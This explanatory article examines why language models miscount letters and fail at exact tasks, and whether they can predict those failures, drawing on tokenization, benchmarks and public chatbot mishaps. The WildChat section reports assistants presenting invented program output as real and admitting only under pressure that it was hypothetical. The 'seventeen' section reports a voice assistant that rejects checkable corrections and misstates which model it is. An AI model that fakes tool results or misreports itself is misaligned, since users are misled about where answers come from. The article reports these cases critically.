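# Do language models know where they fail at letters, arithmetic and exact recall?

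## Tokens, single-pass computation and self-prediction

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These programs can answer questions on almost any subject, yet many have made mistakes on tasks that a patient child can do, most famously counting the r's in "strawberry". Letter counting, long multiplication and word-for-word recall are exact tasks, meaning that each has one correct output and a near miss counts as a failure.

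Such a failure raises the questions of why the model got the task wrong and whether it would have predicted the failure if asked beforehand. People are fairly good at predicting their own failures. Someone who cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their head usually admits it and looks for a pencil. A model that could predict its failures could call a calculator at the right moment, and its users would have some idea of when to check its work. Both questions depend on how a model takes in text and how much computation it does before each piece of an answer.

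### From text to tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. In English, a token is commonly between one character and one word long, according to *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, OpenAI's guide to its open-source tokenizer. The model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next. Tokens are a compromise between letters, which would require many more predictions, and whole words, which would make the list of possible tokens unmanageably long. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which would take 25 predictions letter by letter but takes six for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o's list has about 200,000 tokens.

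Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. It chooses merges by frequency, without regard to syllables or spelling. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them, so the order affects where the text is split. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) gives the example of the string "abcd" with a space before it. If the merge of b with c ranks above the merge of c with d, the result is "a" and "bcd", with the space attached to the "a". If the two merges are swapped, the result is "ab" and "cd".

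GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which are tokens 496, 675 and 15717. Datta (2025), in *Why Models Can't Count 'r's in Strawberry*, got these numbers by running the tokenizer, and the blogger legoktm (2024), in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, got the same ones from OpenAI's web tool. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the bare word into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*. When the word follows a space, as it does in the middle of a sentence, GPT-4o receives it as a single token, number 101830, according to the online essay *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) counts 22 distinct tokens in GPT-4's tokenizer for versions of the word that differ only in capitals,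 a leading space or a neighbouring punctuation mark.

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains that the tokenizer cl100k_base splits a long number into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. People group from the right and write 8,302,080. The tokenizers of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 also allow at most three digits per token, while those of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 take one digit at a time. The patterns are in the source code of docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a third-party version of OpenAI's library. When digits are grouped from the left, which token holds the thousands digit depends on the length of the number, as *IGC* (2025) describes for Llama 3.1 8B. The token "830" stands for 8.3 million at the start of a seven-digit number and for 830 thousand at the start of a six-digit one.

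The way a number is split into tokens can change a model's answers. Singh and Strouse gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 additions with numbers of seven to nine digits. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right and GPT-4 84.4%. With commas, which force the tokenizer to group digits from the right, they got 97.8% and 98.9%. Other separators such as "#" worked about as well for GPT-3.5, so the familiar look of commas is probably not the reason. Without separators, the errors were concentrated in sums whose answer had more digits than either number being added, so that the groups in the answer no longer lined up with those in the question. GPT-3.5 solved 8.25% of these, and in nearly all the rest it got the first three digits right and the fourth, where the second token begins, wrong.

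### Spelling has to be learned

Each token has a number that identifies one row of a table. That row is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model uses in its calculations. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains that the table in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 rows, one for each token. The number for "berry", 15717, does not show that the word contains two r's, so any information about spelling in the vector has to come from training.

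Text gives models clues about the letters in their tokens, because people spell words out, make typing errors and write headlines in capitals, and each of these ties one set of tokens to another. Sato and Sasano trace part of the learning to the meanings of word parts and to grammar, and part to the tokenizer's merge rules, which make certain tokens more likely to appear next to each other. Models learn a good deal this way, though the knowledge is patchy; Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, recovered letters from the token vectors alone. Direct training also helps: GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 English words, and the rate fell to 0.74% after Conde and colleagues trained it further on a separate set of words with the right counts.

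*LLMs can't see pixels or characters* claims that a model can only have memorised a word's letter count. One reader objected that people who hear the word "strawberry" have no letters in front of them either, yet they answer correctly because they can spell and count. The author agreed that models learn spellings, but replied that recalling letters and recalling them while counting are different abilities. An experiment by Rabe and colleagues is consistent with this distinction. They trained a small model of about 800 million parameters with and without spelling information in its token vectors, which they added as a component for each of a token's first 16 bytes. Correct letter counts rose from 12.6% to 27.4% with the spelling information, but both versions failed on all 100 words they were asked to write backwards.

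### One pass, or many

To produce one token, a model runs its input once through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below, combines information across the text and outputs revised vectors. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so it uses the same number per token for hard and easy questions.

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) explains how this limits counting. A person counting the a's in "aababaa" keeps a running total of one, two, two, three, three, four, five, where each value depends on the one before. Within a single pass, a result can feed a later step only by moving up a layer, so the chain of dependent steps can be no longer than the number of layers. A longer text brings more computation, because every layer processes every position, but each layer processes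 all positions in parallel, so the extra computation cannot lengthen the chain.

Zhang and colleagues place the transformer, the design behind most current models, in a complexity class called TC⁰. Roughly, this class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve when their gates can test whether enough of their inputs are on. Counting symbols is in the class, because such a gate already compares a count with a threshold. Theory therefore does not rule out counting in a single pass, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge work suggesting that a transformer with hand-set weights can do it. They argue that ordinary training does not find those weights, and that trained transformers in general fail to extend counting to new cases.

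A chain of thought gets around the limit differently, by having the model write intermediate text before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input for another pass. If a model has L layers and writes T intermediate tokens, its answer can depend on a chain of up to L × (T + 1) layer steps, compared with L for an immediate answer. Reasoning models are trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write such text at length.

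Writing out steps helps a model count only if it can access the individual items. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. Some strings were unbroken, so the tokenizer split them into chunks of a few letters. In others, quotation marks and commas separated the letters, so each letter was its own token. The model either answered immediately or wrote out its count first. The table shows the percentage of correct counts over 1,000 strings per condition.

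| Format of the string | 10–20 letters, immediate answer | 10–20 letters, written steps | 30–40 letters, immediate answer | 30–40 letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain run, several letters per token | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| One token per letter | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

On the short strings, each remedy helps somewhat, and the two together nearly solve the task. On the long strings, written steps over chunked text make results worse, presumably because an error about one chunk carries through to the total.

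The experiment also bears on a disagreement about why models miscount letters in ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues think a large model has enough layers to count to ten internally, and they attribute failures on words like "strawberry" to the tokenizer. Fu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 on 10,000 words and found that errors correlated much more strongly with repeated letters than with the number of tokens, so they attribute the failures to counting. The 50.7% in the table gives Fu and colleagues some support, because GPT-4o-mini still got about half of the short strings wrong when every letter had its own token and it had to answer immediately.

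### Failing, being sure and expecting to succeed

Suppose a model says that "strawberry" has two r's. This is a failure, which anyone can confirm by counting. If someone then asks how sure the model is and it says 95%, it is expressing confidence in a wrong answer it has already given. If someone instead asks in a fresh conversation, before any attempt, how likely the model is to count the letters correctly and it says 95%, it is making a self-prediction.

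A model's performance, its prediction beforehand and its confidence afterward can differ in practice as well as in definition. A model might predict failure and then fail, which means that the limit is real and the model's forecast accounted for it. It might instead predict success, write the word out letter by letter, find a contradiction and end up with low confidence in its answer. Tone is a poor guide to any of these, because a bare "two" doesn't state a probability. General remarks are also weak evidence, because a model can repeat from its training text that language models are bad at counting letters and still give itself a 95% chance of counting them correctly in the next word.

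A model's limit is how often it solves items of a given kind under given conditions. The model knows that limit, in the sense that an experiment can check, to the extent that its predictions match its success rates. The question has to specify the conditions because they can change the rate substantially. On strings of 30 to 40 separate letters, GPT-4o-mini solved 7.9% of items without written steps and 56.1% with them, so a good forecast for one case would be a bad one for the other.

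Researchers score such forecasts in several ways. For each item i of N, let pᵢ be the model's predicted probability of success, and let yᵢ be 1 if the model then solves the item and 0 if it does not.

Overconfidence is the average prediction minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ

A negative result means underconfidence. Because the result is a difference of averages, errors can cancel, so a model that overestimates its accuracy on letters and underestimates it on geography can score zero.

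Calibration is the agreement between predictions and success rates at every level of prediction: of the items to which the model gives 70%, it should solve about 70%. The usual measure sorts items into bins by predicted chance and averages the gaps. If bin k holds nₖ items, with average prediction cₖ and success rate sₖ, then

expected calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |cₖ − sₖ|

A score of zero is perfect. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so overestimates in one bin cannot cancel out underestimates in another, and the result is never smaller than the overconfidence figure for the same items.

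Discrimination is how well the predictions separate the items a model solves from the items it fails. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simpler reading than its name suggests. Pair every solved item with every failed one and count how often the solved item had the higher prediction. With S solved items, F failed items, W pairs in which the solved item ranks higher and T ties,

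AUROC = (W + T/2) / (S × F)

Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. One that solves 60% of its items and predicts 60% for every item is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its predictions don't separate the items it will solve from those it will fail. A model that predicts 99% for everything it will solve and 90% for everything it will fail has an AUROC of 1 but is badly overconfident about its failures. The ranking matters most for deciding when to use a calculator, since someone can look at past results and set the cut-off at 95%. A user who takes a stated 90% at face value needs calibration. AUROC is undefined when a model solves everything or fails everything, because there are no pairs of solved and failed items to compare. Tests of self-prediction therefore need items of mixed difficulty for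 the model under test, and a set that suited GPT-4o may be far too easy for its successors.

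## Miscounts by chatbots in public use

Most of the well-known evidence that chatbots miscount letters comes from users who asked a short question, got a wrong answer and posted it online. Each post shows a failure on one item, and often what happened when the user objected. It almost never includes the chatbot's prediction of whether it would succeed, because people ask for the count without first asking whether the chatbot can do it.

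### "Strawberry", 2024

The most famous wrong answer to the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" is two. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, an August 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, includes several exchanges with chatbots. In one, the user rejected the answer of two, spelled the word out in pieces and counted three r's. The chatbot replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word" to make it seem as if there were three, and did not change its answer. In another, the chatbot agreed that "straw" has an r but said this did not change the overall count.

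The first user had typed out the letters, so the chatbot no longer needed to recall the spelling, but it still miscounted. Tokenization is therefore unlikely to fully explain the error. The earlier wrong answer may also have contributed, because once "two" is in the conversation, text defending it becomes a plausible continuation.

In January 2025, Kyle Orland of the news site Ars Technica asked chatbots for a short paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spell "CODE". Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* (2025) reports his results and adds more trials. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, spelled the word with the first letters and presented them as the second. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 made the same mistake for Orland, while the more expensive o1 pro succeeded after more than four minutes. In the blog's own trials, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini also made the first-letter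 mistake, but o1 came close to a correct answer. Because o1's results varied on the same prompt, a single screenshot is limited evidence of what a model can do.

### "Cranberry", April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the official ChatGPT account on X announced, with the words "at long last" and an image, that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". The post also advertised progress on a riddle that asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where the answer is to drive because the car has to be there.

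That day an X user, Nathan Espinoza, replied with a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted one r in "cranberry", which has three. The reporter for TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) then tried both words with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. It correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry". Asked about the mistake, ChatGPT acknowledged it and blamed a simple counting error. GPT-5.5 also still recommended walking to the car wash.

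TechRadar suggested that OpenAI might have coded the "strawberry" answer as a special case, but nobody has established this, and other explanations fit the pattern equally well. By 2026 many web pages gave the correct number of r's in "strawberry", so a model could have learned that answer from ordinary training text without learning anything about "cranberry". The pattern could also be due to chance, since it consists of only one correct reply and two wrong ones. Testing many words many times each would show whether accuracy on "strawberry" is far higher than on words with a similar pattern of letters. A large gap would show only that OpenAI's fix was narrow, and a narrow fix can come from training as easily as from a rule in the software.

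### "Google", May 2026

AI Overviews, the language-model summaries Google displays above its search results, had trouble with spelling well before 2026. In February 2025, according to Language Log's *AI Overview jokes*, a search for chemical elements ending in "um" but not "ium" returned aluminum as the only one, although platinum, tantalum, molybdenum and lanthanum also qualify.

In late May 2026, TechCrunch reported that Google's AI Overview answered "two" to the search "How many Ps are in Google" and suggested that the query might be about the number googol. PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* reported the same answer in Chrome, where it later disappeared, though it still came up in Firefox. More examples spread over the next few days, and Shrivastava, in *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words*, and Divya (2026) collected some of them.

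| Word | Letter | AI Overviews' count | Correct count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | p | 2 | 0 | PC Gamer |
| enigmatic | r | 1 | 0 | PC Gamer |
| poop | r | 1 | 0 | Shrivastava |
| Google | f | 1 | 0 | Divya |
| Gmail | o | 1 | 0 | Divya |
| Gemini | m | 2 | 1 | Divya |

Shrivastava also lists "journadism" for "journalism", and a reply that correctly found one p in "Trump" but spelled the name "Trpum".

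In five of the six miscounts, the letter does not occur in the word. People rarely ask how many times a letter appears in a word that lacks it, so training text probably contains few such questions, which may explain these errors. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't account for the answer that "Gemini" has two m's. The examples also reflect what users found funny enough to try.

The answer about "enigmatic" is the most informative, because the chatbot counted one r and then spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, with no r. The spelling came too late to help because the model had already written its count, and it cannot revise a token after writing it. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that a model has an encoding for "the" but does not know about its letters, which goes too far as a general account because models learn a lot of spelling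 in training, and this one could spell "enigmatic".

Google told TechCrunch that counting within words was "a known challenge for LLMs" and that it was working on a fix, yet its search page presented the counts as plain facts. Because the answer had vanished in Chrome, PC Gamer's reporter suspected that Google might switch off Overviews for certain queries while it looked for a solution. That would spare users the wrong answers but would not make the model better at recognising its own weaknesses.

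### "Seventeen", September 2026

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a clip of a spoken conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode, posted on 13 September 2026 by a content creator who goes by Husk. Husk asked how many e's there are in "seventeen", and ChatGPT said three. The correct number is four. ChatGPT offered to go through the word, spelled it correctly aloud, and again said three. Husk corrected it several times, pointing out that its own spelling contained four e's, but it repeated three each time. It eventually replied "Alright", but when Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, it answered, "No, it's still three."

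In the clip, the system spelled out nine letters before giving a total, and the total was still wrong. Reciting letters is only part of counting them, and the system kept no running count. Landymore calls the exchange gaslighting, which implies an intention to mislead that the clip cannot establish. The clip does show that a confident wrong count can persist after a correction that any listener could check.

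The system also misidentified its underlying model, telling Husk that it was GPT-6 and "pretty much" the smartest model available. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk on X that ChatGPT Voice was running an older model, GPT-Live-1. The employee said this model can delegate a request to a stronger one but had not done so in the clip. Husk asked why it would not delegate when a user pushes back and asks it to check, and the employee called this a "good point".

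Self-prediction would be useful for delegation, because some part of the system has to decide when a request is too hard for the fast model. A question about the letters in one common word looks easy. The employee's reply does not explain how Voice makes that decision, so we can't tell from the clip whether GPT-Live-1 overestimated its chances or made no estimate. Husk never asked for one. The boast about being the smartest model does not count as an estimate, and it concerned a different model from the one that was talking.

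The viral video can't support Landymore's conclusion that chatbots remain "as prone as ever" to getting simple questions wrong, because people post the failures and ignore the correct counts. Finding out whether the error rate has fallen since 2024 would require testing chatbots on a fixed set of words. The chatbots in the public cases also responded differently to correction. ChatGPT, for example, gave up its answer about "cranberry" as soon as the reporter questioned it.

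### Calculations and code in ordinary conversations

Logs of ordinary use avoid part of this selection problem, because nobody picked the conversations for being embarrassing. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a web page in return for sharing their chats. The page, whose source code is public, gave the models no tools for web access, file uploads or running programs, so whenever the assistant claimed to have run something, the claim was false.

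O'Brien and colleagues used language models to search the 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code for ones in which the user seemed to assume an ability the assistant lacked. They then checked the flagged conversations by hand. After removing duplicates and text in other languages, they had 754 conversations, of which 450 showed at least one such assumption. In 85 conversations the user treated the assistant as a calculator, and in 84 the user asked it to run code or supply its output.

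Often the assistant gave an answer without saying how it had arrived at it, and some of these answers were badly wrong. One user posed a textbook problem about the effective temperature of the Earth. The assistant worked through it to about 0.6 kelvin, where the usual result is roughly 255, and the user moved on to the next problem. Another user asked for the number of parameters in a neural network. The assistant answered 7,155,072, but when the user ran the counting script it had also supplied, the result was 6,565,536. The assistant explained that manual calculations are "prone to human error".

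In other conversations the assistant presented invented output as the result of a program. When asked to show the result of some code, it replied "Here's the result of running the above code" and added plausible text. A user gave it eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. It wrote a Python script and a block labelled as the script's output, which listed two combinations. Both add up to 389, but one includes a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the user's list. In a chess-like game the assistant reported that a random function had "returned the number 3". When the user pressed it on how the call worked, it replied that its numbers had been "purely hypothetical examples".

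A wrong temperature is an error on an exact task, while invented program output is a false claim about where an answer came from, even if every digit is right. For short exercises like those in Python tutorials, the invented output may well be right, which makes it harder for a user to notice that no program ran.

The assistant sometimes declined. O'Brien and colleagues searched its replies for first-person statements such as "I cannot" and found at least one in 25.9% of the calculator conversations, 35.7% of the code conversations and 62.9% of those requesting images or other non-text output. They suggest that the difference may depend on how easily an assistant can fake compliance, since a text-only system can produce a believable number but not a picture. They also warn that their labelling rules favoured conversations in which the assistant did not simply hand over a program, and that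 the word search misses milder disclaimers.

In these logs, refusals come closest to predictions of failure. When one user asked for 56 to the power of 79 times 9,206, the assistant supplied a Python script, and when the user asked what Python would return, it replied that it had no interpreter available. The assistant may have recognised the limits of its mental arithmetic, but it brought up Python unprompted in about half of the calculator conversations, so the script may reflect a habit of answering with code more than any judgement about the sum. The study can't separate these explanations, and it gives no error rate because it did not score the answers. Its counts are also lower bounds on how often users made such requests. The models are old, and many current assistants can run code, which changes what they can truthfully claim.

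### A counting instruction in Claude's system prompt

To deal with miscounting by its chatbot Claude, Anthropic at one time told the model how to count. The instruction was in the system prompt, a text that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its apps in August 2024, as the software blogger Willison (2024) noted.

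The prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, included an instruction for counting words, letters or characters, which Willison (2025) quoted that May. When a user asks for such a count, Claude should think step by step, number each item, and answer only after "this explicit counting step". Numbering every letter forces the model to separate the letters and write out its steps, the combination that worked best in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

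O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* lists the instruction among the prompt's "hotfixes", lines meant to foil well-known trick questions. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Willison similarly compares system prompts in general to warning signs, each of which suggests that something once went wrong. On that reading, the instruction is good evidence that Anthropic's staff expected Claude to miscount when it answered directly. It is poor evidence about whether Claude could predict its own miscounts, because the rule covers every request for a count, easy or hard, and the model can follow it without estimating its chances of error.

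The instruction disappeared with Claude 4, in May 2025. In *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, Breunig (2025) infers from the change in the text that the model had learned in training to count step by step, so the prompt no longer needed to ask for it. This is plausible, though a company might also drop a line to shorten the prompt or because users had stopped complaining. Later prompts have not restored the instruction, at least in their published wording on style and answering. Anthropic's *System Prompts* has no counting instruction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, both from autumn 2025. The sections on tone and formatting also lack one in the Opus 4.7 prompt of April 2026, published in a later edition of *System Prompts*, and in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November.

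These prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps. A developer using Claude 3.7 Sonnet through the API in early 2025 had no counting instruction unless they wrote one themselves, so the same question about "strawberry" could get a numbered count in the app and an immediate guess elsewhere.

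## Tests of letter counting, spelling and character editing

Researchers have built controlled tests of counting letters, spelling words and editing text one character at a time. Unlike the public cases, these tests use a fixed list of items and score every answer. The researchers did not ask the models to estimate their chances of success beforehand, so the results show only where the models fail, which a model's predictions about itself would have to match.

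### GPT-4o and one letter at a time

Conde and colleagues drew their 7,790 words at random from a public list of English words, spread evenly across word lengths. GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 1,188 of them, the 15.25% reported earlier. Many of the words must have had no r, and those are usually easy, so the error rate on words with two or three r's was probably higher. The paper does not print its prompt. The further training paired each word only with its count, so the retrained version most likely answered without writing out steps.

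Conde and colleagues also trained separate versions of GPT-4o on the letters a and m, and tested every version on all three letters. The table shows the percentage of wrong counts.

| Version of GPT-4o | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Trained on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Trained on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Trained on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

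The version trained on r also made far fewer errors on m, although none of its training examples asked about m. The model presumably already had much of the information about m's, and training taught it to use that information. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns in training how many r's each token contains, but the improvement on m shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Oddly, training on r or m left the error rate for the letter a at about 13%, and the paper does not explain why.

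A good self-prediction would have to be specific to the letter being counted. The version trained on r fails on fewer than one word in a hundred when counting one letter and on about one in eight when counting another, so a single estimate for "counting letters" would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

### Ten practical tasks

A one-line program counts letters better than a language model, so Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) built *SubTokenTest* from ten tasks that people might want a model to do. The reasoning in these tasks is easy, and the hard part is handling single characters.

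In some tasks, the model transforms a sequence. It turns a sentence into a log of keystrokes, works out the final text from a log that includes backspaces, encodes and decodes Morse code and Caesar ciphers, or writes the complementary strand of a piece of DNA. In others, it cleans up text by undoing swapped characters, such as α for a, or by masking the middle digits of phone and card numbers. It also draws tables with aligned columns and reads tree diagrams made of slashes. The remaining tasks use grids of characters: maps from the puzzle games Sokoban and FrozenLake, boards of Gomoku (a game won by placing five stones in a row), and pairs of the character pictures that security software draws so people can compare encryption keys by eye. Grids are awkward because a tokenizer often merges several squares into one token, so the model has to work out which square is which.

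Hou and colleagues tested nine models on 1,700 items, including OpenAI's o4-mini, which they ran at both low and high reasoning effort. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on five kinds of item for eight of the ten runs. The "distilled" model is Qwen 2.5 7B after further training on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Type | Keystroke log to text | Masking numbers | Ciphers | Gomoku diagonals | FrozenLake maps |
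|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Large | 0 | 59 | 25 | 34 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Large | 0 | 54 | 30 | 30 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | Large, reasoning | 100 | 98 | 40 | 94 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Large, reasoning | 94 | 96 | 43 | 81 | 99 |
| o4-mini, low effort | Smaller, reasoning | 95 | 86 | 14 | 42 | 79 |
| o4-mini, high effort | Smaller, reasoning | 98 | 88 | 38 | 97 | 87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 33 |
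| Qwen 2.5 7B, distilled | Small, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 18 |

All the models were free to write out steps. GPT-4 wrote an average of 22 tokens per keystroke item, while GPT-5 wrote 1,011. Writing more did not guarantee success. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2,213 tokens on the Gomoku boards and still got only 30% of the diagonals right. The large reasoning models did better partly because they spelled out the tokens. For example, in its written reasoning on Gomoku, DeepSeek-R1 broke each token into characters before looking for a line of five.

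GPT-4 and GPT-5 were released years apart and differ in far more than reasoning, so the gap between their scores shows little about the effect of reasoning alone. The two runs of o4-mini are a cleaner comparison because only the effort setting changed. High effort raised every exact-match score, with gains ranging from one or two points on the keystroke encoding task to 55 points on the Gomoku diagonals, where the model wrote about six times as many tokens.

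GPT-5 got only 40% of the ciphers completely right, but its answers had an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct ones, where similarity is 1 minus the share of characters someone would have to change. Exact scoring marks a long message wrong even if only a few characters are wrong. A similarity of 0.96 is good for a reader who only wants the gist, but a password or serial number with errors would be useless.

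Reasoning training sometimes made the small models perform worse. The distilled 7B model did worse than its original on both kinds of map and on the Gomoku diagonals. The distilled 32B model did much better than its original on the maps, scoring 80% against 47% on FrozenLake, but still worse on the diagonals.

Hou and colleagues also controlled how long the distilled 7B model reasoned about DNA and protein sequences. If it tried to stop early, they inserted a word such as "Wait" to make it continue, and if it ran past the budget, they cut it off. Similarity to the correct answer rose as the budget grew from 256 to 512 tokens, levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048, and then fell. This result comes from one weak model that got none of these items exactly right at its normal reasoning length, and the experimenters forced it to reason for longer. The o4-mini results point the other way, so the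 curve is better evidence that a small model can reason its way from a partly correct answer to a worse one than that long reasoning hurts in general.

The newest model tested in SubTokenTest is GPT-5, released in 2025. The later *SyntaxBench* (2026) also tests character-level reasoning. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues tried variations on the strawberry question with ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. They needed only a few attempts to find variations that produced wrong answers, including a made-up word and a "strawberry" with an extra r. These failures were hand-picked, so they do not show how often the models fail.

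For models released in 2026, the nearest measurement is of counting identical items in long rows, not letters in words. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models of many sizes, with and without written reasoning, and found that the median point at which they stopped giving exact counts was 50 items. English words are much shorter, so many current models can probably count far enough for any word if its letters are already separate. The remaining errors would then come from splitting the word into letters or from answering too soon.

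### One word, joined and separated

Unless its letters are separated, the bare word "strawberry" reaches GPT-4o as three tokens, "st", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model has to know that "st" has none, "raw" has one and "berry" has two, which the input doesn't show, and then add them to get 3. If it has learned only that "berry" contains an r, and not that it contains two, it gets 2, the well-known wrong answer.

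If the user separates the ten letters so that each is its own token, the model no longer needs to know how the word is spelled. It has to compare each token with "r" and keep a running count.

| Token | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an r? | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Running count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

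If the model has to answer at once, it must still work out the whole bottom row in a single pass. If it writes the row out, each step only adds one or zero to the number it has just written. The two changes remove different difficulties, which is why the small GPT-4o mini did so much better with both than with either alone in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier.

The larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet also counted more accurately when the letters were separated. Zhang and colleagues tested it only with written steps. It counted the a's correctly in 86.3% of unbroken strings of 10 to 20 letters and 50.6% of those with 30 to 40. With quotation marks and commas around each letter, it got 93.0% and 87.3%. It did slightly better with only commas and spaces, at 94.9% and 91.4%, perhaps because the quotation marks made its written steps longer. GPT-4o mini's wrong counts of the a's in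 long unbroken strings were all too low, as one would expect if the model overlooked letters inside longer tokens.

Users rarely separate the letters of a word, so the model normally has to recall the spelling itself. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) measured how well small models write out the letters of a single token after seeing a few examples. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, and Amber 6.7B only 58.86%. All the models named the first letter correctly at least 94% of the time, but accuracy fell for letters further into the token. If errors are independent, a model with 94.41% accuracy per token would spell a three-token word correctly about 84% of the time, and counting the letters could add further errors.

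### Spelling, addition and word frequency

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why language models miscount letters in ordinary words. The model may not have learned the word's spelling, it may have learned the spelling but fail to count the letters correctly, or the word may have appeared too rarely in training. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors.

Models learn a good deal of spelling in training. Itzhak and Levy's *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) found that the token vectors of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both small by current standards, contain enough information to spell up to a third of their vocabularies. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that models may learn some spelling along with grammar. For example, a model that learns how English adverbs behave can also learn that many end in "ly".

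In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put each word into a sentence with no question about it, and a simple classifier could read the word's first, last and most frequent letters from the internal vectors of all 16 models. About 70% of that information was already in the token vectors before any layer had run, and larger models did not reliably hold more of it. The classifier could find word length only after the prompt had included a question about it. According to their review of earlier work, token vectors contain only part of the information about letters after the first, and the middle and upper layers seem to reconstruct the rest.

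The test of eight models by Fu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, compares the three explanations most directly. Each model had to return only the letters of a word and their counts, in a fixed format. It had to give each count right after naming the letter, so it could not spell the word out or keep a tally first. The best model, the large GPT-4o, made at least one mistake in 17% of the 10,000 words, and the four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters did so in 63% to 74%.

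Most of the models reliably found letters that occur once and rarely gave a positive count for a letter that is absent from the word. This suggests that missing spelling knowledge was not the main cause of their errors, since it should have made them often overlook or invent letters. Google's AI Overviews answered differently about the f in "Google", though those were a few examples that users had chosen to post. The errors in the test were concentrated on letters that occur more than once, where most of the wrong answers were too low.

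Fu and colleagues then looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word, either in the same token or in different tokens. A model that misses double letters inside a token should make more errors when both copies are in the same token, while a model that has trouble adding across tokens should make more when they are in different ones. The error rates were similar, which supports their view that the models' difficulty is with counting. The results also fit a simpler explanation they mention, that a model may lean towards answering 0 or 1 because most letters in most words occur once or not at all.

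Word frequency had almost no effect on errors. Fu and colleagues ranked the words by their frequency in a trillion-word collection of web text and compared the ranking with the errors. The correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, was between −0.05 and 0.02 for all eight models, compared with 0.45 to 0.72 for the number of repeated letters. The web collection only approximates each model's training data, which the companies do not publish, but any sizable effect should still have shown up. Frequency may matter for glitch tokens, which occur so rarely in training that a model learns almost nothing about them.

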